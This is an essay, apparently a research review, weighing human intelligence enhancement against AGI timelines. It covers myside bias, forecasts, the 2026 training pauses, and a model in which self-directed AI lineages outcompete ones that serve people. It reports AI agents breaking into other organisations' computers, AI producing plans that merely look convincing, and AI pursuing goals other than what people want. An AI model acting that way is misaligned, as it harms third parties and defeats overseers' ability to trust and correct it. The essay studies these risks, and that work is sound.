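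Yudkowsky and Soares think people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might be able to align AI. Such people might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they wouldn't. Einstein worked out general relativity from limited evidence, long before satellites gave engineers a practical reason to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers to work on alignment from limited evidence too, with years or decades available.

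According to one argument, enhancing people might be better than asking an AI to solve alignment because developers can't reliably check a plan to control a superintelligence. They might therefore reward an AI for plans that merely look convincing. An enhanced person could also produce such a plan, but wouldn't have been trained with rewards for doing so.

Einstein is also evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. He spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism that didn't work. Despite having the ability to produce a great theory, he didn't recognize when to abandon a bad one. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that he wasn't smart enough. Nobody can test that reply yet, but psychologists can test whether people get better at judging their own ideas as ability rises within the normal range.

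### Intelligence and myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of what one already believes. It is probably the bias that matters most here, because an AI developer's career, fortune and reputation may depend on believing that AI is safe enough to build.

In 2007, Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested whether more intelligent people are less biased by their personal stakes. In two experiments, they asked 1,484 university students to rate disputed factual claims about smoking, drinking, religion and the sexes. They compared the ratings of students with different stakes, such as smokers and non-smokers judging a claim about the harm from smoking. If intelligence reduced the bias, the gap between the groups should have been smaller among more intelligent students. In eight comparisons, they found very little sign of this.

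In another experiment, they told Americans about a car that was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it when it was American. Again, people with higher test scores weren't noticeably less biased.

Intelligence does help people avoid other mistakes. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Maggie Toplak report that almost every other bias they studied was weaker in more intelligent people, but myside bias was not. Even people who described themselves as open-minded showed about as much of it as others. In the two studies in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, none of 15 individual traits, including how readily people question their first answer, reliably predicted myside bias.

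More ability could make the bias worse. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of figures that was easy to misread. When the table described a skin cream, numerate people were more likely to interpret it correctly. When it described a ban on carrying guns, numerate people did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. But a large replication in 2021 found no good evidence that numeracy increases the bias, so the original result may not be reliable.

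Other evidence is more encouraging. *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* found that students who already knew more about a topic showed less myside bias, both in what they looked at and in the arguments they produced afterwards. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* calls the wider evidence on analytic thinking and scientific literacy contradictory. Knowing a subject well may help more than general ability does, but enhancement before birth wouldn't provide that knowledge.

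These studies don't include anyone with the abilities Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. But they show hardly any downward trend to extrapolate, so the hope that enhanced researchers would see through their own rationalisations has little support.

Benson-Tilsen expects intelligence to help anyway. A smarter researcher could more easily work out what a dangerous AI would do, and he thinks people find it harder to deceive themselves about concrete dangers than abstract ones. Someone who understands how HIV spreads will recoil from an infected needle, even though the virus is invisible. This is plausible for some people, but many surgeons and pilots understand the dangers of their work well and still cut corners.

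### Whether abler people cooperate more

Safer AI may depend on rival companies agreeing not to race, and the evidence for enhancement looks better here. In a 2019 paper, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested university students' abstract reasoning and split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups. The students then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After every round, players had a 75 per cent chance of playing the same partner again.

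A player who betrayed a cooperator therefore gained 2 points immediately, but lost 23 points in every later round if the partner then stopped cooperating. With three more rounds expected on average, the total loss was 69 points. Both kinds of group began with similar rates of cooperation, but the higher-scoring groups moved towards almost full cooperation while the lower-scoring groups cooperated less and less. Sorting people by agreeableness or conscientiousness made only a temporary difference.

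The abler students seem to have cooperated because they understood that they would earn more by doing so. When another round was less likely, the difference between the groups largely disappeared. This makes the result harder to apply to AI. A company that believes the first to build AGI will win permanently won't expect many more rounds, and a cleverer executive may see more clearly how the company would gain from betrayal. The experiment also used small sums of money and rules that everyone knew. It suggests that able people would be good at keeping an agreement once the incentives were right, but it doesn't show that they would create those incentives.

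### Which research able people choose

One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 11 million people had an IQ above 145 and said that almost none of them were working on AI risk, giving the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who wasn't. The reader argued that these people might not have thought about the risk ten years earlier, but most had since heard the warnings, so intelligence didn't seem to make people much better at deciding what is important. Later estimates in the same exchange ranged from about 1 million to 7.5 million people, which doesn't change the argument.

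Benson-Tilsen replied that good strategic judgement probably requires high ability and other traits that nobody has identified. He thinks people with those traits could do much more with a higher IQ, while cleverness and hard work could partly, though inefficiently, make up for lacking them. He therefore still sees great value in enhancement, along with good upbringing and a culture in which enhanced children would learn to think well.

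His reply is reasonable, but it makes the benefit depend on traits that enhancement might not change. The objection isn't decisive either, since most very able people don't work on AI capabilities. The effect would depend on how enhanced people divided themselves between safety and capabilities research. If they chose as today's researchers do, both fields would grow by the same proportion, and that alone wouldn't make safety research succeed first.

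Financial incentives make a worse split likely. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen points out that society rewards people for building powerful AI but gives them little reason to do work whose benefits are distant and shared by everyone. Very able children might also be drawn to AI because they can work on it alone, especially if they have few friends who can keep up with them.

He also thinks a more able population would weaken these incentives. If millions of human geniuses were curing cancer and making better films, people would have less reason to risk building AGI for those benefits. More prosperous societies might look after gifted children better and have more capacity to regulate research. And if many obviously brilliant people said that AGI was too dangerous, researchers would find it harder to dismiss the warning as ignorance.

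Something close to that last test has already happened. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it too, but their companies kept developing AI. Competition can keep people building something they accept is dangerous, so having more brilliant critics might not stop them.

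Critics say that cleverer people will work on the wrong things. Benson-Tilsen answers that fixing this is also a hard problem that needs more brainpower. That may be true, but it doesn't show that cleverer people would choose to fix it.

Regulators might not keep up with enhanced AI designers. Explaining the danger to voters and negotiating international agreements take time, and most people already alive wouldn't receive much enhancement. Arguments over enhancement could also distract governments. Benson-Tilsen compares the possible result to tax evasion, where people can find loopholes faster than officials close them. He also argues that widely available enhancement would help the majority restrain the few, but this would take a long time if parents adopted it gradually.

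### The reversal test

Many objections to enhancement seem to imply that people are exactly as intelligent as they should be. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test for such cases in 2006. Under this test, someone who thinks that both raising and lowering human intelligence would be bad should explain why the present level is best. Otherwise, the objection may come from status quo bias, a preference for things as they are.

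They also proposed a stronger version. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and doctors offer a permanent genetic treatment that exactly cancels its effect. Most people would accept it. Years later, the poison disappears, leaving everyone more intelligent than before the poisoning. Few people would want to add a new poison to restore the old level, which suggests they don't object to the higher one.

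Benson-Tilsen applies the simpler test to AI. He argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk and that the current level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so raising it would probably help. He concedes that this isn't really a proof.

His first premise is less obvious than he suggests, because slower researchers would take longer to build AGI. In the invented example, halving both speeds would still mean that AGI arrived before the safety work was finished, but everyone would have ten more years to negotiate a ban or find another solution. Someone who shared Muehlhauser's view could therefore say that lower intelligence would reduce this risk, without showing any status quo bias. Lower intelligence would still be terrible for medicine and much else, which may be why most people instinctively answer no.

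Benson-Tilsen replies to the test in *HIA and X-risk part 2* by arguing that laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction could disrupt them. Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs can justify keeping things the same. But this is a reason to go slowly, not to think that the current level is best forever.

### What enhanced people would want

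Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced people would be easier to trust than AI because they would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. This is convincing for modest enhancement, since a child who gained a few IQ points from embryo selection would be no more unusual than a slightly brighter sibling.

But ordinary human motives include greed, cruelty and loyalty to one's own side, so they are not especially safe. Von Neumann, whom supporters of enhancement often cite as an example of great ability, reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might reasonably fear a seizure of power. They would start with people who were already visibly altruistic, raise their intelligence slowly, and put them in an institution with good incentives. Selecting for altruism would be easier with adults than with embryos, since nobody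 can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic.

A reader of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* raised a different worry about larger changes, which is that nobody knows how to make a mind much more intelligent while keeping its values the same. The reader considered this as much a problem for humans as for AI. It applies most clearly to an adult with a powerful brain implant, who might come to want quite different things. Enhanced children have no earlier adult values to lose, but they might grow up to reject their parents' values, as many children do. Nobody can say how much ordinary human feeling would remain in people as far from the human average in intelligence as Hsu imagined.

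Bostrom described a possible safeguard for enhancing digital copies of human brains. Operators would enhance a few copies first, while unenhanced copies watched them for signs of corruption. The rest would receive the same change only if the first few passed. Any copy that failed would get no further enhancement and no part in important decisions. But people can design and check such tests only on minds they already understand, and an enhanced mind might be able to hide what it wanted. The method would be much slower with children, because each check would take decades.

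Benson-Tilsen worries that enhanced people might be unusual in other ways. The first parents to use a controversial technology might be unusually willing to ignore warnings, and might pass that attitude on to their children. The children could become overconfident if they were always the cleverest people in the room, or bitter if others persecuted them. A small group of enhanced people who knew each other well might make the same mistakes, and other people might defer to them too easily. These are guesses, but most of them could be right even if enhancement didn't directly change anyone's values.

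Unequal access would make this worse. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, partly because giving it only to good people would be impractical and unfair. He also thinks this assumption makes his case harder to argue, since he can't claim that only responsible people would benefit. But new fertility treatments usually go first to people who can pay. For at least one generation, the power would probably belong to a minority, even if nobody intended that.

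### Whether moral enhancement should come first

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that cognitive enhancement could be dangerous unless people also became more moral. They reasoned that science gives small groups the means to do enormous harm, and that it is easier to kill many people than to save as many. They also thought evolution had equipped people to care about those close to them, but not about strangers or the distant future.

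For example, suppose that 10,000 people know how to make a weapon that could destroy civilisation, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them will is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000

or about 9.5 per cent a year. If enhancement doubles the number who know how, the risk rises to about 18 per cent, even though the new people are no worse than the old ones. The same reasoning applies to powerful AI if a small group can build it. But the calculation leaves out the people who would use their extra ability to detect or prevent an attack.

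Persson and Savulescu recommended research on drugs and genetic changes that might make people more altruistic and fair, though they admitted that effective methods were probably far off. The philosopher John Harris objected that doing right has moral worth only if people are free to do wrong. He also thought that people become more moral largely by reasoning better, which cognitive enhancement might help them do. Elizabeth Fenton pointed out that scientists may need the progress Persson and Savulescu fear to invent moral enhancement.

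The evidence that a drug could make people more moral is poor. In 2005, researchers reported that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting in a game played for money. About 45 per cent of those who took it handed over the maximum amount, compared with 21 per cent of those who took a placebo. A much larger replication in 2020, with 677 men, found no overall effect. Other experiments suggested that oxytocin could make people favour their own group, which would not help rival countries cooperate over AI.

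A reader of *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* proposed offering free cognitive enhancement to people who also accepted a moral upgrade, but recognised that somebody would have to decide what counted as an improvement. A government or company with that power could choose obedience instead of kindness. Genetic scores also predict personality much less well than IQ, so embryo selection could add little moral improvement to a gain in intelligence. Parents and schools remain the main means of moral enhancement, and they might not understand unusually able children.

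### Joint research by people and AI

People could instead try to make AI safer by improving how they work with it, without changing human biology. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose that developers build AI specifically to do research with people. They say this would be faster and safer than building AI that improves itself without human involvement.

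Weston and Foerster want developers to measure how well an AI collaborates with people and train it to do better, as developers already do for coding. People and AI would choose problems together, design experiments, analyse failures and develop safety methods. The AI would become more capable, while the people would learn more and have repeated chances to change direction. Weston and Foerster use "co-superintelligence" for the result, in which AI has also helped people go beyond their present abilities.

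This proposal avoids several problems with genetic enhancement. It works with adults whose characters are already known, and they can stop using a tool that proves harmful. It may also suit safety research, because an AI could suggest many ways a plan might fail and people could judge which ones matter.

Weston and Foerster argue for these benefits but report no experiments. They work at Meta, which develops AI and would benefit if faster progress were also safer. Their claim about speed is plausible as long as people and AI have different strengths. But they also expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs usually do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the better of the two at the task. A company racing its competitors would then have a reason to remove people from the work, unless it valued their judgement enough to accept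 slower progress.

The comparison of speed-ups applies here too, because an AI that is good at research can help with capabilities as well as safety. Weston and Foerster note that some harms happen because models aren't capable enough, for example when a model doesn't notice that someone is tricking it into ignoring its rules. Better capabilities could fix such failures, but they wouldn't necessarily fix an AI that understands what people want and pursues something else.

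Weston and Foerster also favour open publication, with some limits to prevent misuse. This would let outsiders check safety claims, but it would also spread advances in capabilities. They expect success to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself, so human involvement would give people more chances to influence the outcome but would not remove the danger such a system would pose.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to relying on AI for alignment because people who can't recognise a correct solution may approve a bad one that an AI explains well. Joint research would be safer if it made people better at checking the AI's work. The studies of pupils and programmers suggest that this will happen only if people keep doing some of the hard thinking themselves, even when the AI could finish sooner.

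## Whether enhanced people could arrive in time

Genetic enhancement is slow because scientists have to develop the method, parents have to use it, and their children have to grow up and train. AI companies release new models every few months, so somebody may build AGI before any of these children can take part.

### How long genetic enhancement takes

A child conceived in early 2030 would be born by the end of that year and could begin a research career at 25, around 2055. Very able people sometimes start younger, but even von Neumann was 22 when he finished his doctorate, so this might save only three years.

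Companies already sell embryo selection for IQ, but it adds only a few points. Hsu's loop requires a stronger method, such as repeated selection or editing in cells that a laboratory then turns into eggs. Benson-Tilsen guesses that with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists could plausibly develop such a method in five to ten years. If funding began in 2027, the first children born this way would start doing research between about 2058 and 2063.

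Those dates assume that some country allows the work and that parents volunteer at once. A commenter debating Benson-Tilsen expected doctors to watch one lightly modified generation reach adulthood before trying anything bigger. The commenter put gains of 20 or 30 IQ points about 50 years away, but called this a wild guess. It may be too cautious, since clinics offered IVF to other couples before the first IVF baby had grown up. But few parents would use the technology at first, so when the first enhanced children turned 25, there would be too few of them to form a research field.

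### How fast AI is improving

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve of roughly this form:

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

*P* is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half, so *h* is the AI's 50 per cent time horizon.

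An AI with a two-hour horizon may still fail at some jobs that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks have clear instructions and results a computer can check, unlike most real work. The professionals timed on the tasks are also new to them, so they take longer than somebody who knows the project. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

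The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it grows nearly fivefold during a pregnancy. Extending the trend across a whole childhood would be unreasonable, since 25 years would contain 75 doublings. But going from a 16-hour task to a 2,000-hour task, a full working year, would take only seven doublings, or 28 months.

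In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because it had too few tasks that long. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

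*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every four months, an error that size would move any predicted date by about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more able people, a possibility that remains untested.

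*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Relying largely on OpenAI's internal data, it finds that the horizon for 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of about three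 hours on real work, well below the 16 hours or more that the best models reach on METR's tasks.

But the same figures show rapid growth. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. If the tasks were otherwise comparable, the horizon more than doubled in seven months.

Even on a much slower trend, AI would be able to do long research tasks before the children were old enough to do research. Suppose the horizon on real research was three hours in late 2026 and doubles only once a year. It would reach a working year after a little over nine doublings, around 2036, when a child conceived in 2030 would be five. A long horizon isn't the same as AGI, and AI could still lack judgement in 2036. But for enhanced children to arrive in time, progress would have to slow far more than Naam's evidence suggests.

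### What forecasters expect

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The milestones it predicts include an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's version of AGI, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

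These forecasts have moved a lot. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, brought his median date for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the group clarified that its dates assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. At that point, Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

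By 10 November, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

The main reason was a METR study of Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026)). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence (Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)), so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

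Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, there was less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November. They then discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate, and the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining ones was February 2027. A surprise that big is a reason both to expect AI sooner and to trust the model less. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't use the full model, range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and said there might be mistakes.

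The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Metaculus, a website that combines many volunteers' predictions, gave later dates in July 2026. Its forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a kind of Turing test, do well in language and mathematics tests, and learn an old video game. The forecast for the first "general AI system" was October 2032. That system must pass a harder Turing test and be able to assemble a model car, so poor robotics could delay it even if AI had already taken over AI research.

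The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May, in which AGI meant AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrived by then, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Multiplying the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

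Part of the gap comes from definitions. A company could automate its own research years before AI outperformed nearly all lawyers and teachers. The date when research is automated matters more for enhanced designers, because their work would add little to AI progress after that. The institute's panel also answered before most of the evidence from 2026 appeared, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

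The table assumes that parents begin using a strong embryo method in 2030, which is earlier than Benson-Tilsen's guess allows.

| AGI arrives in | Embryo methods | Methods for adults | AI assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | No children yet | Almost certainly too late | Already in use |
| 2033 | Children aged about 2 | Only after an unexpected breakthrough | Could matter |
| 2045 | Children aged about 14 | Could matter if somebody finds a method | Could matter |
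| 2055 | First few start work | Could matter if somebody finds a method | Could matter |
| 2070 | Up to 15 years' experience | Could matter if somebody finds a method | Could matter |

AI assistance is the only enhancement that could help in every row, and it helps only while people still add something to what the AI can do alone.

### Hsu's forecast for 2050

Hsu expected machines to be much smarter by 2050, and the people who built them to be smarter too. His prediction about people has nearly failed already, because anyone who starts a research career at 25 in 2050 was born by 2025, before anybody could use a strong genetic method. Embryo selection might have given a few of them a few extra IQ points. His more cautious claim, that the genetic engineering of cognitive ability would probably have begun by 2050, could still come true.

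In his Nautilus essay, Hsu described AI as a search through an effectively infinite space of possible programs. He wrote that evolution had solved the problem by brute force over billions of years, but people had little idea how to find the few programs that would behave intelligently. He compared confident AI experts to islanders who find the wreckage of wartime aircraft and think they could make an aluminium propeller.

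Developers trained large neural networks on text that people had written, adjusting each network to reduce its errors. This let them use the results of human thought without repeating the evolution that produced it. They also made systematic progress without the deeper understanding that Hsu thought they would need.

He was also wrong to expect biology to keep pace with machines. Since 2015, AI has gone from recognising images to doing research tasks, while genetic prediction of IQ remains weak. Ethical concerns haven't slowed AI in the way he imagined either. AI companies paused some work in 2026, but mainly because their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, not because they feared harming a sentient machine.

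### Replies to the timing objection

Benson-Tilsen thinks there is a "quite substantial chance" that there will be enough time for genetic enhancement. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave AGI a better than even chance of coming after 2050, which supports his view. This won't convince anyone who thinks AI research will be automated by 2030, but nobody can rule out a long delay.

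He also argues that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose extra funding lets the first enhanced researchers start work in 2055 instead of 2065. This helps if AGI arrives between those dates, because the researchers would otherwise have been too late. It also helps if AGI arrives after 2065, because they get ten more years to work before then.

The benefit depends on how likely AGI is to take decades to arrive. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year from late 2026, the chance that it hasn't arrived by 2055 is 0.95^29, or about 23 per cent. For 2065 it is about 14 per cent. The funding therefore raises the chance that enhanced people start work before AGI by about 9 percentage points. If the yearly chance is 20 per cent, the gain is only about 0.14 percentage points.

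Assuming a constant yearly chance is probably unfair to Benson-Tilsen's argument, because a ten-year stall in AI would suggest a serious obstacle and make a further long delay more likely. His argument justifies some spending on genetic enhancement as insurance, but it doesn't justify making enhancement the main plan for AI safety.

Enhancing adults would avoid most of the delay, because a trained researcher could benefit at once. Benson-Tilsen says brain implants and signalling molecules could in theory be much faster, but neither has made healthy people much better at research. Developers would also need years to find a method and test its safety, so even adult enhancement would probably come too late if AGI arrives around 2030.

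AI built specifically for biotechnology might speed up the biology, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but it can't make a child grow up faster. If AI cut the development of a strong embryo method from ten years to one, the first enhanced people would start work around 2054 instead of 2063. The total wait from 2027 would fall by only a quarter, from 36 years to 27. AI could help more with adult methods, since nobody has to grow up after the laboratory work is finished. But an AI able to do ten years of biology in one year could probably speed up AI research too.

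Some people would instead build a safe AGI first and then use it to develop enhancement. This may be a good way to improve human lives, but the enhanced people would arrive too late to help make that first AGI safe.

### A halt long enough for enhancement

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the timing objection. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They doubt that adults far more able than Einstein could solve alignment while racing AI companies, even if medical advances soon produced such people. They think success would take many enhanced researchers working for many years, perhaps decades. They therefore want governments to shut down frontier AI development first.

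They want a halt because they think companies will kill everyone if they continue, and they regard enhancement as one promising use of the time a halt would provide. They admit it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they want people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway.

They don't say how long the halt would have to last, but the dates above allow an estimate. If the first children conceived with a strong method began research between 2058 and 2063 and needed ten years to finish it, they would be done between 2068 and 2073. A halt that began in 2027 would then have to last 41 to 46 years. If a method for adults took ten years to develop, the halt would still have to last about 20 years.

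Slowing AI down instead would require almost as much restraint. If AGI is five years away at the present pace, delaying it until 2068 would mean holding progress to about an eighth of that pace for 41 years.

The pauses of 2026 were far shorter than a 41-year halt. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it also put on hold until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

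In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in work on its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. But by 26 November it had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). OpenAI was therefore releasing new models within three months of announcing the pause, although the release doesn't show when training resumed.

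Companies have also proposed slowing down together. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to pace their development. They would start by placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinate between companies and countries. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. In November, OpenAI suggested that companies track the pace by publishing how well their new models predict text. This could help enforce a limit if someone set one.

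Others want a complete halt. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board and spoke in a personal capacity, wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Meeting that condition could in principle take decades, but a company that thought it had solved its security problems would want to restart much sooner. For enhanced people to arrive in time, governments would have to maintain the halt while the children grow up, perhaps through ten American presidential terms.

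A halt of that length would also become harder to enforce. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every three years, it would grow about 10,000-fold in 40 years. Training that now takes a huge data centre might then need only a modest building, and inspectors would have far more places to check. Governments could slow this by restricting chip development, but then the halt would cover much more of the economy than just AI companies.

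## What would keep the relationship beneficial to both sides

If a halt fails or ends, people will have to live with AI systems that can outperform them at most work. Hsu expected ordinary people, enhanced people and machines to collaborate, but gave little reason to think machines would keep cooperating once they no longer needed people.

In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, "Darwin among the Machines", that machines would develop until people were to them what horses and dogs are to people. According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), he expected machines without emotions to become wiser than the best human being. But he thought they would still need people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring, so it was "reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly". In the letter, which appears in *A First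 Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, he argued that people are kind to farm animals because they need them, and even that eating meat had made animals happier overall. Still, he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

Farm animals are poor evidence for his case. People depend on chickens for food but keep billions of them in crowded sheds. Horses show what can happen when the dependence ends. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries took over their work.

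### A model of AI that depends on people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns Butler's suggestion into a mathematical model. An AI lineage is a group of AI instances that behave alike, such as the deployed copies of one model family. The copies earn money and attention, which make more copies possible. Training introduces variation, and lineages compete for computing power. Behaviour that leads to more copies of a lineage becomes more common, even if no AI wants to reproduce.

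Lo and Zhao call an AI instance aligned if it spends some of its resources on a service that benefits people, and self-directed if it spends all of them on copying itself. This definition covers only behaviour, so an AI that helped people purely to get repaired would count as aligned. Most alignment researchers would also want to know what it would do once it could repair itself.

Helping people takes resources that an AI instance could otherwise use for itself, so self-directed instances should normally outcompete those that help. A healthier or richer human population can support more AI, but this doesn't offset the disadvantage, because every lineage benefits, including those that contributed nothing. Alignment can spread only if people give aligned lineages extra benefits.

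Copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and often the same data centres, so one fault could disable them all. Lo and Zhao suggest that if people preferentially restored the instances that had helped them before such a disaster, alignment would work as insurance for the AI.

The model has a generation for each cycle of training and deployment. Suppose that a disaster strikes in a given generation with probability *p*. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves *m* copies and an aligned one leaves *m*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the cost of helping. After a disaster, people restore each aligned instance with probability *s* and each self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. A restored instance leaves *h* copies. The lineage may also be able to restore itself, which adds *a* copies per instance.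 If a share *f* of the lineage is aligned, its average growth is

*p* ln(*h*[*fs* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)] + *a*) + (1 − *p*) ln(*m*(1 − *cf*))

The first term covers disastrous generations and the second covers normal ones. The formula uses logarithms because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a single very bad generation can cancel many good ones. In the long run, the lineage with the highest value outnumbers the others.

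Suppose the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, helping lowers the growth factor by 10 per cent, *m* is 2 and *h* is 1. Suppose also that people always restore the right instances and AI can't restore itself. A wholly self-directed lineage doubles in every normal generation but dies out in the first disaster. A wholly aligned lineage grows 1.8-fold in normal generations and survives every disaster intact. A half-aligned lineage grows 1.9-fold in normal generations but loses half its instances in each disaster.

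Over 100 generations with five disasters, faster growth alone would make the half-aligned lineage about 170 times as large as the wholly aligned one. The disasters shrink it by a factor of 32, so it finishes about five times as large. Half is the best share in this example because, with perfect targeting and no self-restoration, the best value of *f* is *p*/*c*.

Nothing quite like these disasters has happened to a major AI system. The closest case of people choosing to restore one may be GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought back for paying users within days because so many people complained. Users got back a model they liked, but it tended to flatter them, so it is less clear that they were rewarding a model that was good for them.

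### How alignment can disappear

Alignment pays less when people make mistakes or when AI can recover alone. In general, the best aligned share is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*/*h*)/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative. The table keeps the same probability of disaster and cost of helping.

| How often people target correctly | AI can't restore itself | AI's own capacity is 20% of people's | AI's own capacity is 60% of people's |
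|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 50% aligned | 31% | 0 |
| 90% of the time | 38% | 14% | 0 |
| 70% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

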